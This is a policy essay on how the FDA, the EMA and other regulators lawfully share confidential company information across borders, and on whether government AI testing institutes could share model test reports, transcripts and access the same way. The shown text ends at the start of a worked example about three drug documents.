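# How drug, financial and nuclear regulators share confidential information across borders, and whether AI institutes could do the same

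## What regulators hold in confidence and why they may not simply pass it on

Officials who license medicines, supervise banks, police securities markets or inspect nuclear plants need to see information that companies keep from everybody else. Because these companies mostly operate across borders, a drug reviewer near Washington and another in Amsterdam may hold much the same file on the same medicine. Each could learn from the other's assessment, but the law normally forbids them to discuss the file. Over several decades, regulators have found lawful ways to share such information, using written promises, special statutes, the owner's consent and treaties. Government institutes that test advanced AI models, often before release, now face similar legal limits, and the regulators' methods may or may not work for them.

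A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its trial results, some of them unpublished, and an account of how the factory makes the product. These submissions often include what the company regards as trade secrets (Officer, Meyers and Smyth, 2022). A bank's supervisor sees who borrowed, how much, and against what security. Under the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, a bank examiner who discloses borrowers' names or their collateral without permission commits an offence. A nuclear regulator sees the reactor vendor's design and the safety calculations behind it. The volume of records can be enormous. The Justice Department's *Wright v. HHS* (2025) summarises a case in which one request to the FDA covered about 5.7 million pages of records on COVID-19 vaccines.

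Companies must hand this over to get a licence, and they cannot take it back afterwards, because the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public Information* rules bar anyone from withdrawing records from the FDA's files. In return, they expect the regulator to keep it confidential. A rival with the process description could skip years of trial and error, and a rival with the unpublished trial results would learn which doses did not work without having to test them. In *Public Information; Communications With State and Foreign Government Officials* (1995), the FDA explained that the law lets it withhold such records to protect intellectual property and the incentive to do research.

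Companies also care about who else has a copy of their files, because each additional regulator that holds one is another place it could be stolen from. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, disclosed a cyberattack in which intruders had accessed documents from the application for the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine. According to BioNTech's *Statement Regarding Cyber Attack on European Medicines Agency* (2020), the documents were on an EMA server, and neither BioNTech's systems nor Pfizer's had been breached. *The EMA covid-19 data leak* (2021), a *BMJ* article, reports that more than 40 megabytes of data from the agency's review ended up on the dark web.

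### The terms, applied to one vaccine

That vaccine, sold as Comirnaty, is a convenient example because lawsuits under the US Freedom of Information Act have since forced the release of much of its paperwork.

*Non-public information* is the broadest term. The FDA's *Confidentiality Commitments; Responding to Unauthorized Disclosure of Non-Public Information* (2023) uses it for anything that US law protects from disclosure to the public, including company secrets, personal data and the agency's own draft regulations, so the information need not belong to a company. The trade journal Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Marks Was Frustrated About Slow Completion Of 2021 Comirnaty Review* draws on internal emails that were non-public while the review was under way. In them, Peter Marks, a senior FDA official, complained about the pace of the work and appeared to want approval weeks before the staff did.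 RAPS's *EMA says leaked documents manipulated* (2021) reported that similar material leaked from the EMA, including internal emails about the evaluation of COVID-19 vaccines, and that the perpetrators had doctored some of it before publishing it.

*Confidential commercial information* is a narrower category, meaning valuable business data of a type that firms customarily hold in strict confidence. Comirnaty's unpublished trial data were a clear case in the summer of 2021, until the FDA licensed the vaccine that August. The court in the Justice Department's *Pub. Health & Med. Pros. for Transparency v. FDA* (2023) quoted an FDA regulation that makes the safety and effectiveness data in a vaccine's file available to the public once the agency has issued a licence, barring extraordinary circumstances.

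A *trade secret*, in US drug law, is a commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device for making or processing goods that results from innovation or substantial effort. It must relate directly to production, so a customer list does not qualify, though it can in ordinary business law. The best example for Comirnaty is the method for making its lipid nanoparticles, the fatty shells that carry the vaccine's mRNA into cells. Less than three weeks before licensing, the FDA's Smith (2021) emailed Pfizer with questions about a document on this step at the plant in Puurs, Belgium. The document's title is now public, but licensing did not open the manufacturing file to disclosure as it did the trial data. The FDA released its *CBER CMC BLA Review Memo* (2023), its staff's assessment of the manufacturing, with passages blacked out under the exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial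 information, even on the pages that list abbreviations.

It can be hard to tell trade secrets from confidential commercial information. *The BMJ* asked regulators what percentage of the mRNA had to be intact for them to accept a vaccine, and according to Scimex's *Commercial mRNA COVID-19 jabs may not contain enough mRNA*, the EMA, the FDA and Health Canada all answered that the criteria were confidential. Such a threshold is closely tied to a manufacturing method but isn't one itself, so a lawyer could probably argue for either category. The choice matters because US law protects trade secrets far more strictly. Agencies also define the terms differently. The Treasury's rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Confidential commercial information*, includes trade secrets in that term, while the FDA keeps the two separate. A foreign recipient would struggle to tell which meaning an American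 correspondent had in mind.

Under the FDA's rules, marking a document "confidential" does not by itself put the agency under any obligation. A company may, however, formally designate material as exempt from release, and the designation lasts ten years. If someone then requests the material and the FDA thinks it may have to release it, the agency normally notifies the company and gives it ten working days to object.

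### Telling one can mean telling all

Suppose an FDA reviewer wants to send an unpublished safety analysis to her counterpart in Canada. Section 20.89 of the Code of Federal Regulations opens by giving communications with foreign officials "the same status as communications with any member of the public". Under section 20.21, once the FDA has properly disclosed a record to one member of the public, every other member may have it too. Together, these rules would make sending the analysis to Canada count as publication, and anyone who then asked for it, including a competitor, would have a claim to it.

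The same rules forbid the FDA to release a company's secrets to the public at all, so the reviewer must not make any disclosure that counts as publication. Without an exception, she has to keep quiet, and the Canadian regulator has to do its own analysis. The exceptions that follow the opening words of section 20.89, the most important dating from 1993, can now allow her to share them.

The FDA treats officials of the American states the same way by default, so the rules don't reflect a particular suspicion of foreigners. Even another federal department may receive certain trade secrets and commercial information only as the statutes protecting them allow, and it must agree in writing not to pass on any exempt record without the FDA's permission. Equal treatment is a sensible way to stop officials from favouring particular journalists or companies, but it works poorly when the "member of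 the public" is another regulator with the same job.

In the 1970s, foreign governments suggested that the FDA exchange non-public safety and effectiveness data with them. The agency declined, partly, it later said, because its commissioner thought the rules proposed in 1974 would meet the need. By 1992 it had changed its mind and proposed a looser rule. It cited the HIV drug ddI, for which the restrictions had hindered the sharing of important information with Canadian officials, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Could Share "Confidential" Information With Foreign Governments*. A year later, in a statement quoted in Pink Sheet's *Confidential Information Release May Require Written Authorization*, the agency blamed limits on data sharing for the gap between American and European approval times for two biological medicines, Neupogen and Proleukin. That claim deserves some caution, because the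 agency was answering commenters who thought its new rule unnecessary, and approval times can differ for many other reasons.

### The criminal ban

The Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, backs up the disclosure rules. It makes it a crime for a federal officer or employee to disclose, "to any extent not authorized by law", information that they obtained through official work and that concerns anyone's trade secrets, processes, operations, style of work or apparatus, or their income, profits, losses or expenditures. The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and the offender also loses the job. Despite its name, the Act reaches well beyond trade secrets as drug law defines them, and covers most of what a regulator would find in a company's file in any industry.

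Section 301(j) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act adds a further ban for drug manufacturing. Nobody may reveal a secret method or process learned through the agency's regulatory work, except to the health department's own staff and, where relevant, the courts. The FDA also warns its staff that the owner of improperly disclosed information may sue both the agency and individual employees for damages. Officials therefore ask what authorises them to send a document to a foreign colleague before they ask whether the colleague would find it useful.

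The Trade Secrets Act bans only disclosures that the law does not authorise. It contains no general list of permitted disclosures, but an official who has a valid authorisation elsewhere in the law commits no offence under the Act. Much of the history of cooperation between regulators consists of people creating such authorisations.

### Three questions that people run together

Whether a regulator can share confidential information with a foreign authority usually involves at least three separate questions. In this section, A is the authority that holds the information and B is the foreign authority that wants it.

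1. May A disclose the information?
2. Can B keep it secret?
3. What may B do with it?

A's own law, such as section 20.89 and the Trade Secrets Act, determines whether A may disclose a file, but B's ability to keep it secret depends on B's law and security. A sincere promise from B's officials gives little protection if their freedom of information law requires them to release the file or their parliament can demand it. The FDA, for example, must hand over its records when the chairman of a congressional committee makes an authorised request. Security can also fail when a regulator holds a file lawfully, as it did when hackers stole part of the Comirnaty file from the EMA.

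People most often forget to ask how B may use the information. B could keep a document secret from the public and still use it to fine the company, or give it to a ministry that owns shares in a competitor. The FDA counts it as an unauthorised disclosure if a foreign agency passes shared information to another branch of its own government that has given no commitment. The public may never learn of such onward sharing, but it can harm the company as much as a leak.

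### AI institutes and the three requests

AI institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are government bodies that test advanced AI models. They examine, for example, whether a model could help somebody carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon, and how easily a user can get round its safeguards. In November 2024 institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). They said in its mission statement that their work might include joint testing and sharing results from domestic evaluations "as appropriate", but did not define what would be appropriate. Most institutes have no legal power to compel access, so they see an unreleased model only if its developer agrees to show it to them. A developer that distrusts an institute can often stop cooperating,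 whereas a drug company that distrusts the FDA must still apply to it to sell in America.

Now suppose that institute A has tested an unreleased model with the developer's permission. Institute B, in another country, asks A for:

1. the test report;
2. transcripts of the tests, along with the technical documents that the developer supplied;
3. access to the model, so that B's staff can put their own queries to it.

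A's report will probably contain things A learned from the developer, much as the FDA's review memo contains Pfizer's secrets, so A may not be free to share it even though A wrote it. Transcripts may show step by step how to defeat the model's safeguards. The technical documents may explain how the developer trained the model. Training is about the closest thing in AI to a manufacturing process, but it is far from clear whether the FDA's definition of a trade secret would cover it. When it comes to access to the model, A may have nothing to pass on except a login that the developer controls. With access, B could ask the model its own questions and find out things A never knew, without needing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, so that whoever copies them has the model itself).

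A general agreement to cooperate would not be enough for A to share any of this with B, at least if the institutes worked under the FDA's rules. The FDA's *International Agreements & Information Sharing* explains that such an arrangement does not by itself allow the agency to share non-public information. Regulators rely instead on four more specific devices. In a *confidentiality commitment*, B states in writing that it has the authority to protect the information and promises not to make it public. According to the FDA's *Confidentiality Commitments*, the document never requires either side to share anything. A *statutory gateway* is a provision of law that permits A to disclose protected information to named recipients on stated conditions. The FDA's *Disclosure of Trade Secret Information to Foreign Governments* (2019) lists the officials who may use one such provision. With a *waiver*,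 the owner of the information consents in writing to A's sharing it with B. A *treaty clause* makes confidentiality a duty under international law for the parties to an agreement, whether they are states or an international organisation such as the International Atomic Energy Agency.

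## The FDA–EMA confidentiality commitments and cluster meetings

American and European drug regulators had been meeting regularly since 1989, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Information Sharing Agreement between the United States Food & Drug Administration* (2003), but they had no standing arrangement for sharing confidential files until 12 September 2003, when the FDA exchanged letters with the European Commission and the EMA. The letters provided the written assurance of secrecy that the FDA's rules require from a foreign agency. Later letters have replaced them and still govern how the agencies share confidential files.

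### From a two-year trial to trade secrets

In its letter, the FDA (2003) listed seven kinds of information that the two sides might exchange. Some were less sensitive, such as draft regulations and notices of recalls. Others came from the most sensitive part of a company's file, including the contents of applications still under review. Each side agreed to consult the other whenever a third party asked for documents that the other had supplied. Experts visiting the other agency had to sign their own confidentiality statement before seeing non-public information. The arrangement would last two years, and the participants would assess it at least once a year.

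The parties called the arrangement "a useful tool in transatlantic regulatory cooperation" when they extended it for another five years (FDA, 2005). In a separate letter from June 2005, which is easy to confuse with the extension, the Commission's health and consumer department promised to protect FDA information about products that both of them regulated (FDA, *DG SANCO Europe*, 2005). The plan that followed dealt partly with food safety alerts. Under it, either side could withhold information to protect, for example, commercial secrets, and some exchanges about particular companies might need those companies' approval first (FDA, 2005).

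In September 2010 the FDA and the EMA exchanged new confidentiality statements with no end date. In a press release, *European Medicines Agency and U.S. Food and Drug Administration extend confidentiality arrangements* (2010), the EMA attributed this to the "positive experience gained" since 2003.

The FDA still could not share trade secrets. It blacked them out of the reports it sent to Europe, and the National Academies' *Regulating Medicines in a Globalized World* (2020) explains that the number of redactions made the reports less usable. On 23 August 2017 the two sides therefore signed what regulators call a "super confidentiality commitment", which allows the FDA to share certain trade secrets. This was possible only because Congress had recently added section 708(c) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The immediate benefit was access to full factory inspection reports, but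 the EMA told Pink Sheet that the commitment also covers other non-public information about medicines, before and after approval.

The 2017 texts replace the commitments of June 2005 and 2010 for drugs but leave them in force for other products. The FDA's *International Collaboration / Pediatric Cluster* page still lists the 2010 text for biologics, the class of medicines that includes vaccines. An official who wants to send a file may first have to work out which text applies to the product.

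### What each side promised in 2017

The 2017 commitment consists of two documents, one from each side, and the promises in them differ.

**Authority to protect.** The Commission's health department, by then renamed DG SANTE, and the EMA certify that they can keep the FDA's information from the public so far as it falls under the exceptions in the EU's law on public access to documents, as the EU's Court of Justice interprets them. These exceptions, in Article 4 of Regulation 1049/2001, protect international relations, personal privacy and companies' commercial interests, among other things. The protection for commercial interests does not apply if an overriding public interest requires disclosure.

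If somebody asks for an FDA document, DG SANTE and the EMA "will in good faith rely on any appropriate exceptions" to refuse, according to the text on the FDA's website. The footnotes expressly preserve the person's right to ask them to reconsider and then to go to court, so DG SANTE and the EMA can't guarantee that the document will stay confidential. They don't have to resist release if the sponsor has agreed to it in writing, or if the United States has declared a public health emergency to which the information is relevant.

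The EMA had sounded much firmer in 2010, when it said on the FDA's *EMA Europe* page that it would not publicly disclose FDA information without the FDA's agreement, apart from personal data released with the person's consent and anything the European Court of Justice might require. It based that promise on Article 4.1(a), the regulation's exception for international relations. DG SANCO had explained in its June 2005 letter that a disclosure could endanger its relations with the FDA. This is a rather clever way to protect a company's file, because it treats disclosure as diplomatic harm, and the exception for international relations has no public-interest override.

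The wording of the European promise became weaker in 2017, just as the FDA agreed to share more. The most likely explanation is that the new text describes EU law more accurately. No EU agency could have waived the public's rights under an EU regulation, regardless of what it told the FDA in 2010.

The FDA promises not to publicly disclose European information unless the owner, the person whose data are involved, or the European side agrees in writing. It makes no exception for emergencies, and it cites the US statutes that allow it to make this commitment, including the Trade Secrets Act.

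Each side commits to telling the other promptly if a court or legislature tries to obtain shared information, and to taking all appropriate measures to keep the information from the public if it has to hand it over. But DG SANTE and the EMA will give notice only if this does not harm the investigation or inquiry, and they will ask the court or parliament for permission first. The FDA might therefore learn of a demand late, or perhaps never.

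Each side will also promptly report any change in its laws or policies that would affect its ability to keep its commitments. This clause matters because the whole arrangement depends on what each side's domestic law permits. For example, a court ruling that narrowed Article 4 could weaken the European commitment even if the EMA had done nothing wrong.

The commitment text is least specific about how a foreign regulator may use a company's information. The European side will use trade secrets from drug factory inspections only for civil and administrative regulatory purposes, and it certifies that it has the authority to obtain such information by other means. The text has no comparable limit for other information, such as unpublished trial results. Its opening paragraph places all sharing within cooperative regulation or law enforcement, but nearly all the specific promises are about public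 disclosure.

The EMA works closely with the national regulators of EU member states, so completely banning it from passing FDA information to them would have been impractical. The EMA and DG SANTE may share FDA information with a national regulator that has its own arrangement with the FDA covering the same material. Until such an arrangement exists, the EMA may continue to pass on information other than trade secrets under its existing cooperation agreement with the national regulators. For trade secrets, the FDA must approve each recipient individually. *EMA and FDA to Begin Sharing Commercially Confidential Information* (Brennan, 2017) reports that the FDA told RAPS it must sign an arrangement with each EU country before anyone may share unredacted inspection reports there. The EMA and DG SANTE must also keep the FDA informed when they pass on a trade secret, and tell the recipient that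 it is one. The FDA's document has no clause on onward sharing.

The commitments have no legal force. In both documents, the signatories state that they do not intend to create rights and obligations under international or other law. A company whose secret leaked could not sue on the commitment, and neither agency could take the other to a tribunal for breaking it.

Like other commitments of this kind, the two documents leave sharing optional. The FDA may provide trade secrets at its discretion when the Europeans ask for them. It could refuse every request without breaking its commitment, although the Europeans would presumably share less in return.

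### The clusters

A *cluster* is a standing group of specialists from the EMA, the FDA and often other agencies who hold regular calls about one field. In 2007, when the agencies updated their plan for carrying out the arrangement, they had five clusters: cancer, children's medicines, medicines for rare diseases, vaccines, and pharmacogenomics (the study of how genes affect a patient's response to a drug). The EMA's *Cluster activities* page, revised in July 2026, describes 29, most of which meet monthly or quarterly.

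Much of the discussion concerns medicines that no regulator has approved. The oncology early dialogue cluster, which began in 2025, discusses cancer drugs that companies are still testing in patients. In the neuroscience cluster, specialists compare their evaluations of marketing applications. Members of the pharmacovigilance cluster, which follows the safety of medicines in use, learn of regulatory action before the public does. Canadian officials take part in many of these clusters. A Health Canada witness told parliamentarians that colleagues talked to the FDA and the EMA almost monthly about products under review in all three places (openparliament.ca).

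Under the EMA's *Implementation Plan for Medicinal Products for Human Use* (2007), the two agencies also exchanged quarterly lists of the applications that each had received, was still reviewing or had decided. Reviewers could ask for more information about anything on the lists that interested them. The confidentiality commitment does not require a reply, but the agencies aimed to answer urgent requests within 24 hours, expedited ones within four working days and standard ones within two weeks. A named contact at each agency tracked the exchanges.

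#### The Pediatric Cluster

The Pediatric Cluster is one example. A company that wants to sell a new medicine in both America and Europe usually has to plan studies in children for both regulators. The FDA's reviewers might accept evidence from adults for teenage patients, while the EMA's reviewers might want a separate trial. Unless the reviewers talk to each other, the company may enroll children in trials that one regulator considers unnecessary.

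The FDA and the EMA set up the cluster in 2007 to prevent this. Japan's regulator joined in 2009, Canada's in 2010, Australia's in 2014 and Switzerland's in 2025, which makes six. The EMA's *Pediatric Cluster Terms of Reference* (2026), last updated in June 2026, sets out the procedure:

1. A member proposes a topic, preferably two weeks before the monthly call. It may be a particular medicine, a disease or a general question.
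2. About a week before the call, the FDA's Office of Pediatric Therapeutics sends round the agenda and background documents. These may include the company's plans for studies in children and the agencies' own reviews. The FDA's chemistry reviews go out without trade secrets.
3. The specialists talk for about two hours. They may discuss doses, the age of the children, what the trial should measure, or whether a trial is ethical.
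4. They decide what, if anything, to tell the company.

Agencies exchange documents only through their designated contacts, using secure government email or, for large documents, a shared file system. A prospective member can spend six to twelve months as an observer, during which it also receives the documents. Guests such as the World Health Organization may attend only while the discussion is confined to public information.

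The cluster has no confidentiality agreement of its own. It relies on the bilateral commitments between its members, and six agencies make fifteen pairs. This structure gets clumsier with each new member, but it lets an agency join without the others having to renegotiate. No member may disclose what another has shared without that member's permission.

Companies don't attend. Since 2018 the FDA and the EMA have sometimes told a company directly that its product came up and what action the specialists agreed on. They can also send a *Common Commentary*, a summary of one or two pages explaining where the agencies agree and sometimes where they cannot. It is not formal advice and binds nobody. The FDA and the EMA draft it, and both have to approve it before it goes out. A company may request a commentary, or ask the cluster to discuss its drug, but the agencies' specialists decide whether to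 do so. (A company that wants formal advice from both agencies can apply for parallel scientific advice, a separate programme that it starts itself.)

The agencies have sent commentaries since 2012. Citeline's *Oncology Benefits Most From EMA-FDA Pediatrics 'Cluster' Informal Advice* reported an early count of 15, with cancer and digestive diseases benefiting most. Commentaries on a single product stay confidential, but the public can read a few general ones, for example on Gaucher disease, a rare inherited disorder, and on planning studies of COVID-19 products in children.

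### Do patients get medicines sooner?

Teixeira, Kweder and Saint‐Raymond (2019), in *Are the European Medicines Agency, US Food and Drug Administration, and Other...*, reviewed the clusters and described near-daily contact between the FDA and the EMA. This is good evidence that officials find the exchange worth their time, but weaker evidence that it changes decisions. It would be hard to measure how many children avoided a redundant trial because the agencies had talked.

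Regulators also share reviews through two related programmes, both of which have produced figures on speed. In Project Orbis, which the FDA started in May 2019, regulators from several countries review cancer medicines together. The other regulators can attend the FDA's internal review meetings or, if they join later, use its finished reviews. In the Access Consortium, the regulators of Australia, Britain, Canada, Singapore and Switzerland divide up the work on an application. One agency may assess the trial data for all those taking part, while the others check its work. In both programmes, each country still makes its own decision.

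*Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment* (Skerritt, Mayer and Francer, 2025) collects the results of Orbis and Access. By early September 2024 the FDA had approved 101 cancer medicines or new uses of them through Orbis, and at least one other participating country had also approved 88 of these. Access had led to the approval of 60 new active substances by the end of 2023. The table shows, in days, how two intervals differed from those for medicines outside each programme. *Submission lag* is the time between a company's first application anywhere, usually to the FDA, and its application to the regulator in question. *Review time* is how long that regulator then takes.

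| Regulator | Access: submission lag | Access: review time | Orbis: submission lag | Orbis: review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | −374 | −27 | −395 | +23 |
| Canada | −272 | −5 | −165 | −77 |
| Singapore | −347 | −86 | −39 | −94 |
| Switzerland | −257 | −102 | −233 | −120 |
| Brazil | not a member | not a member | −90 | +50 |
| Israel | not a member | not a member | −75 | +2 |

The biggest gains are in submission lag. Access regulators received applications 68 to 93 days after the FDA did, compared with 330 to 467 days for other medicines. Cutting this delay helps patients as much as shortening the review by the same amount.

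But a company decides when to apply, and these programmes select companies willing to apply early. The FDA says in its account of Orbis that it chose drugs with a major impact on patients and asked their makers to apply to the other countries as close as possible to the FDA submission. A shorter lag is therefore partly a condition of joining. Companies probably also volunteer the medicines they most want to sell worldwide, and they might have filed many of those early anyway.

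Review times are less open to this objection, and the results are mixed. Canada and Switzerland reviewed Orbis medicines faster than other cancer medicines, but Australia, Brazil and Israel took longer. Selection affects these comparisons too, because a medicine must qualify for the FDA's priority review to enter Orbis, and other regulators may also review a drug faster if it looks important. The FDA approved Orbis medicines in 215 days, compared with 240 for other cancer medicines, and Skerritt and colleagues attribute the difference to priority review. They are enthusiastic about such programmes overall, and some of them work for the drug company Eli Lilly, which has an interest in quicker approvals.

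A more convincing test would take medicines of similar importance whose companies all wanted joint review, and compare those that were accepted with those that were not. Even that would measure the effect of joint review as a whole. Confidentiality commitments make it lawful for regulators to exchange the files, but joint review also requires staff time and the companies' cooperation.

The figures also provide little evidence about the FDA and the EMA in particular. The EMA has never been a full member of Access, and *FDA notes “continued growth” of Orbis collaborative review program* (Eglovitch, 2023) reported that it planned to join Orbis only as an observer. The EMA runs its own scheme, OPEN, in which regulators from countries such as Australia, Canada and Japan evaluate a medicine in parallel with the EMA and attend some of its meetings. Skerritt and colleagues found no statistics yet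 on whether OPEN has led to faster approvals.

More recent numbers for Orbis suggest that companies' willingness to take part can change for reasons unrelated to secrecy. The FDA's *OCE Regulatory Programs 2024* counts 23 approvals that year, some already included in the total of 101. Only five were for new products. *Project Orbis Participation in the Context of Evolving U.S. Drug Pricing Policies*, a conference abstract covering 2020 to 2025, reports a noticeable decline in participation and discusses it in the context of American proposals to tie drug prices to those abroad. Under such a policy, a company that launches early in a country with lower drug prices could earn less in the United States. That is a plausible reason to stay out of Orbis, but the timing alone doesn't establish that pricing caused the decline.

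### Why a non-binding promise might hold

The FDA can share a company's manufacturing secrets under a document that has no legal force, but the agencies do have a practical way to punish a breach. In the 2017 texts, each side acknowledges that public disclosure "could seriously jeopardize any further scientific and regulatory interactions". Since all sharing is discretionary, the agency whose information was disclosed could stop sharing the next day, without proving anything to a court. Both agencies would lose a lot, because reviewers who had come to rely on the other agency's analyses would have to do without them.

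Much of the promise also repeats duties in domestic law, and most of its strength comes from the statutes it cites. An FDA employee who leaked a European company's secrets could be prosecuted under the Trade Secrets Act even if the FDA had never written to the EMA. Through the commitment, the FDA informs its foreign partner of that protection and takes on a duty to warn of changes.

The agencies also expanded the arrangement slowly. They agreed to it first for two years, then for five, then indefinitely, and the FDA included trade secrets only after 14 years. According to the EMA's *Confidentiality arrangements* page, the two agencies have routinely placed liaison officials in each other's offices since 2009. An official who can ask about a suspicious disclosure in person probably has a better chance of resolving it than one who has to write a formal letter.

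These incentives work only if a breach comes to light. The favourable reviews of 2005 and 2010 are some evidence that the arrangement works, but the agencies conducted them and had reasons to deal with any embarrassing lapse in private. The commitments do not require them to tell the company about a breach, and they include no specific duty to report a theft. The clauses on giving notice deal with courts, legislatures and changes in the law, so they would not obviously have covered the 2020 hack in which Comirnaty documents were taken from the EMA. The cooperation survived that attack, and the two agencies have started at least four new clusters since. A company deciding whether to trust the arrangement might still be more concerned about the EMA's computer security than about its commitments.

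If AI institutes made similar commitments, these would help most with the first of the three requests, the test report. Institute B could promise to keep the report secret, and A could then send it if A's own law and its agreement with the developer already allowed that. The same promise could cover transcripts, which are similar to the detailed reviews that drug regulators exchange, although a leak could endanger more than the developer's business. The developer's technical documents would be harder to share because they may contain the equivalent of trade secrets, and the FDA needed a new statute before it could share trade secrets even with a longstanding partner. The commitments would not settle access to the unreleased model, because they protect information that A already holds and chooses to pass on, and give neither institute any right to let the other use the developer's model.

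## The US statute that lets the FDA share trade secrets

When the FDA wrote to the EMA in 2003, it could offer to share most of a drug company's file but not the company's trade secrets, because section 301(j) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act prohibited it. To share those, the FDA needed either each company's consent or a new law. Congress passed one in 2012, but it is much narrower than "sharing trade secrets" suggests.

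### Why the FDA could not write its own exception

Two federal bans on disclosure protect a drug company's file, and the difference between them is a few words. One of them, the Trade Secrets Act, punishes only disclosures that the law does not authorise. The FDA concluded that it could authorise disclosures itself, by regulation. When it proposed a rule on sharing information with US state officials in 1995, it explained that an employee who passed on confidential commercial information under the rule would be making an "authorized" disclosure and so would not break the Act.

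Section 301(j), the ban on revealing secret manufacturing methods, has no such wording in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*. Its exceptions cover only the health department's staff, the courts and Congress. The FDA can't add foreign governments by regulation, let alone by a memorandum of understanding, which normally creates no legal duty.

The ban exists for the manufacturer's benefit. The Department of Justice's *Memorandum Opinion for the Chief, Torts Section, Civil Division* (1978) concluded that the government could give a court vaccine makers' secrets, with the makers' consent, in lawsuits over the 1976 swine flu immunisation programme. A 1934 Senate report had described the ban as a safeguard for manufacturers' property, and the department's lawyers saw no wider social value in the secrecy. An owner can therefore waive the protection, but the FDA can't waive it on the owner's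 behalf.

Drug law defines a trade secret so narrowly that section 301(j) does not cover most of a company's file. The FDA needed only a regulation to share that part with foreign regulators.

### The regulation for commercial information

The FDA's 1993 rule created what is now paragraph (c) of section 20.89, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Communications with foreign government officials* (2015). To send confidential commercial information abroad, the FDA goes through these steps:

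1. It checks that the recipients do a job like its own, and that the disclosure is part of cooperative regulation or law enforcement.
2. It obtains a written statement from the foreign agency establishing its authority to protect such information. The agency must also commit in writing not to disclose it unless the sponsor gives written permission or the FDA confirms that it is no longer confidential.
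3. An authorised FDA official makes at least one of three findings: that the sponsor has agreed in writing, that the disclosure would be in the interest of public health, or that the recipient is a foreign scientist visiting the FDA for a joint review or training.

A disclosure that passes these steps does not count as publication, so a competitor cannot demand the same record.

The public health finding is broad. It requires that sharing would give the foreign government information about a product's safety, efficacy or quality, or about an investigation, and an official could probably say that of almost any unpublished trial result. When someone asked for objective criteria in the parallel rule for American states, the FDA refused, arguing that companies would then dispute the criteria instead of discussing public health. Companies also asked for notice whenever the FDA shared their information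 without consent. The FDA rejected that too because, as it repeated in the Federal Register (2000), a notice could warn a manufacturer that a foreign regulator was about to act against its product.

According to the FDA, by 1998 the sponsor had consented to the sharing in almost every case, and the agency usually shared its own discussion of the data, because the foreign regulator already had the data from a separate application. In 1995 the FDA said it knew of no misuse or leak since the 1993 rule. That was reassuring but not very strong evidence, since it covered only two years and a foreign ministry that used the information to help a local manufacturer would have been unlikely to report it.

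An epidemic in Haiti showed that the rule didn't cover international organisations. Nearly 90 children died of kidney failure after taking a locally made acetaminophen syrup contaminated with diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent. The FDA inspected the manufacturer and wrote a report containing some confidential commercial information. The Pan American Health Organization, which was helping Haiti's health ministry investigate, asked for the report. The FDA could have shared it with a foreign government on the usual conditions, but not with the organisation. According to the Federal Register, the organisation got the information only after others had made it public.

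In 2000 the FDA extended the rule to international organisations set up by governments, such as the World Health Organization. Such a body must give the same written assurances as a foreign agency, and it can't pass the information to its member governments without written permission from the sponsor or the FDA. Drug companies and a trade association objected, and one commenter asked how the FDA would enforce such a promise. The FDA replied that it would stop cooperating with any organisation that broke its promise, and that the president could withdraw the legal immunities that many such bodies enjoy in the United States. It had earlier pointed out that a company harmed by a foreign government could petition the US Trade Representative. The threat to stop cooperating is believable, but a company whose data had leaked would probably find the other two remedies slow and uncertain.

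None of these changes applied to trade secrets. Paragraph (c)(2) still excludes them from what the regulation lets the FDA share, except with visiting scientists or where the company consents in writing. FindLaw's copy of the paragraph has the same wording as the 2015 edition, so anyone who read only the regulation would miss the gateway that Congress has since created.

### What Congress permitted in 2012

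The FDA asked Congress for help because drug manufacturing had spread around the world and the agency could not inspect every plant itself. It wanted to make more use of foreign regulators' inspections, which meant sharing its own findings in return. BioPharma-Reporter's *Trade secret changes critical to regulatory sharing, FDA says* (2012) describes how Peter Beckerman, a senior policy adviser at the agency, made this case to a congressional subcommittee in February 2012. He assured the members that the FDA wanted to share only information about manufacturing processes, not "the secret formula for Coke". This somewhat understated the request, because section 301(j) specifically protects secret manufacturing processes.

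On 9 July Congress added two subsections to section 708 of the Act, which stands in the same title of the U.S. Code. Subsection (c) is the gateway. It allows the FDA to give a foreign government trade secrets after three steps:

1. The Commissioner of Food and Drugs certifies that the government has both the authority and a "demonstrated ability" to protect trade secrets. The Commissioner must take this decision personally.
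2. The government signs a written agreement to protect the information until the sponsor permits disclosure in writing or the US health secretary declares a public health emergency that is relevant to it.
3. The FDA establishes that the information falls into one of two permitted cases, one for inspections and one for dangerous drugs.

The inspection case lets the FDA share information about a facility inspection under two conditions. The FDA must reasonably believe that the foreign government has authority to get the information some other way, unless the written agreement already establishes this. The agreement must also limit the government to using the information for its civil regulatory purposes. The first condition is clever because it limits what the company can lose. If a foreign regulator could send its own inspectors to the plant, an FDA report saves it a trip but gives it no new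 power over the company.

The FDA may share any other trade secret only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a drug "has a reasonable probability of causing serious ..." to people or animals, and only as part of an investigation or to alert the other government that it may need to start one. Congress did not apply the limit on civil use to this case, so a foreign authority could apparently use such a warning to prosecute someone. That makes sense when a medicine has been poisoned, because the person responsible may be a criminal.

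The emergency provision gives companies more reason to worry. The foreign government must promise confidentiality, but the minimum promise required by the statute stops binding it once the health secretary declares a relevant emergency, even if the sponsor objects. The government doesn't have to publish anything, and its own law may still forbid it to. But in a pandemic, a vaccine maker would have to rely on that law to protect its manufacturing process when the process was most valuable.

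Only the Commissioner may certify a government, but the directors of the FDA's drug, biologics and veterinary centres, along with other senior officials, may decide on individual disclosures. The FDA's 2019 delegation also allows them to approve a series of disclosures at once.

### Three documents about one drug

Suppose a company has applied to sell a new drug, and the FDA holds three documents about it: a summary of an unpublished trial, a full report on the factory, and the part of the application that describes a secret production method. An FDA reviewer wants to send all three to the EMA, which the Commissioner has certified. Nobody has asked the company for consent.

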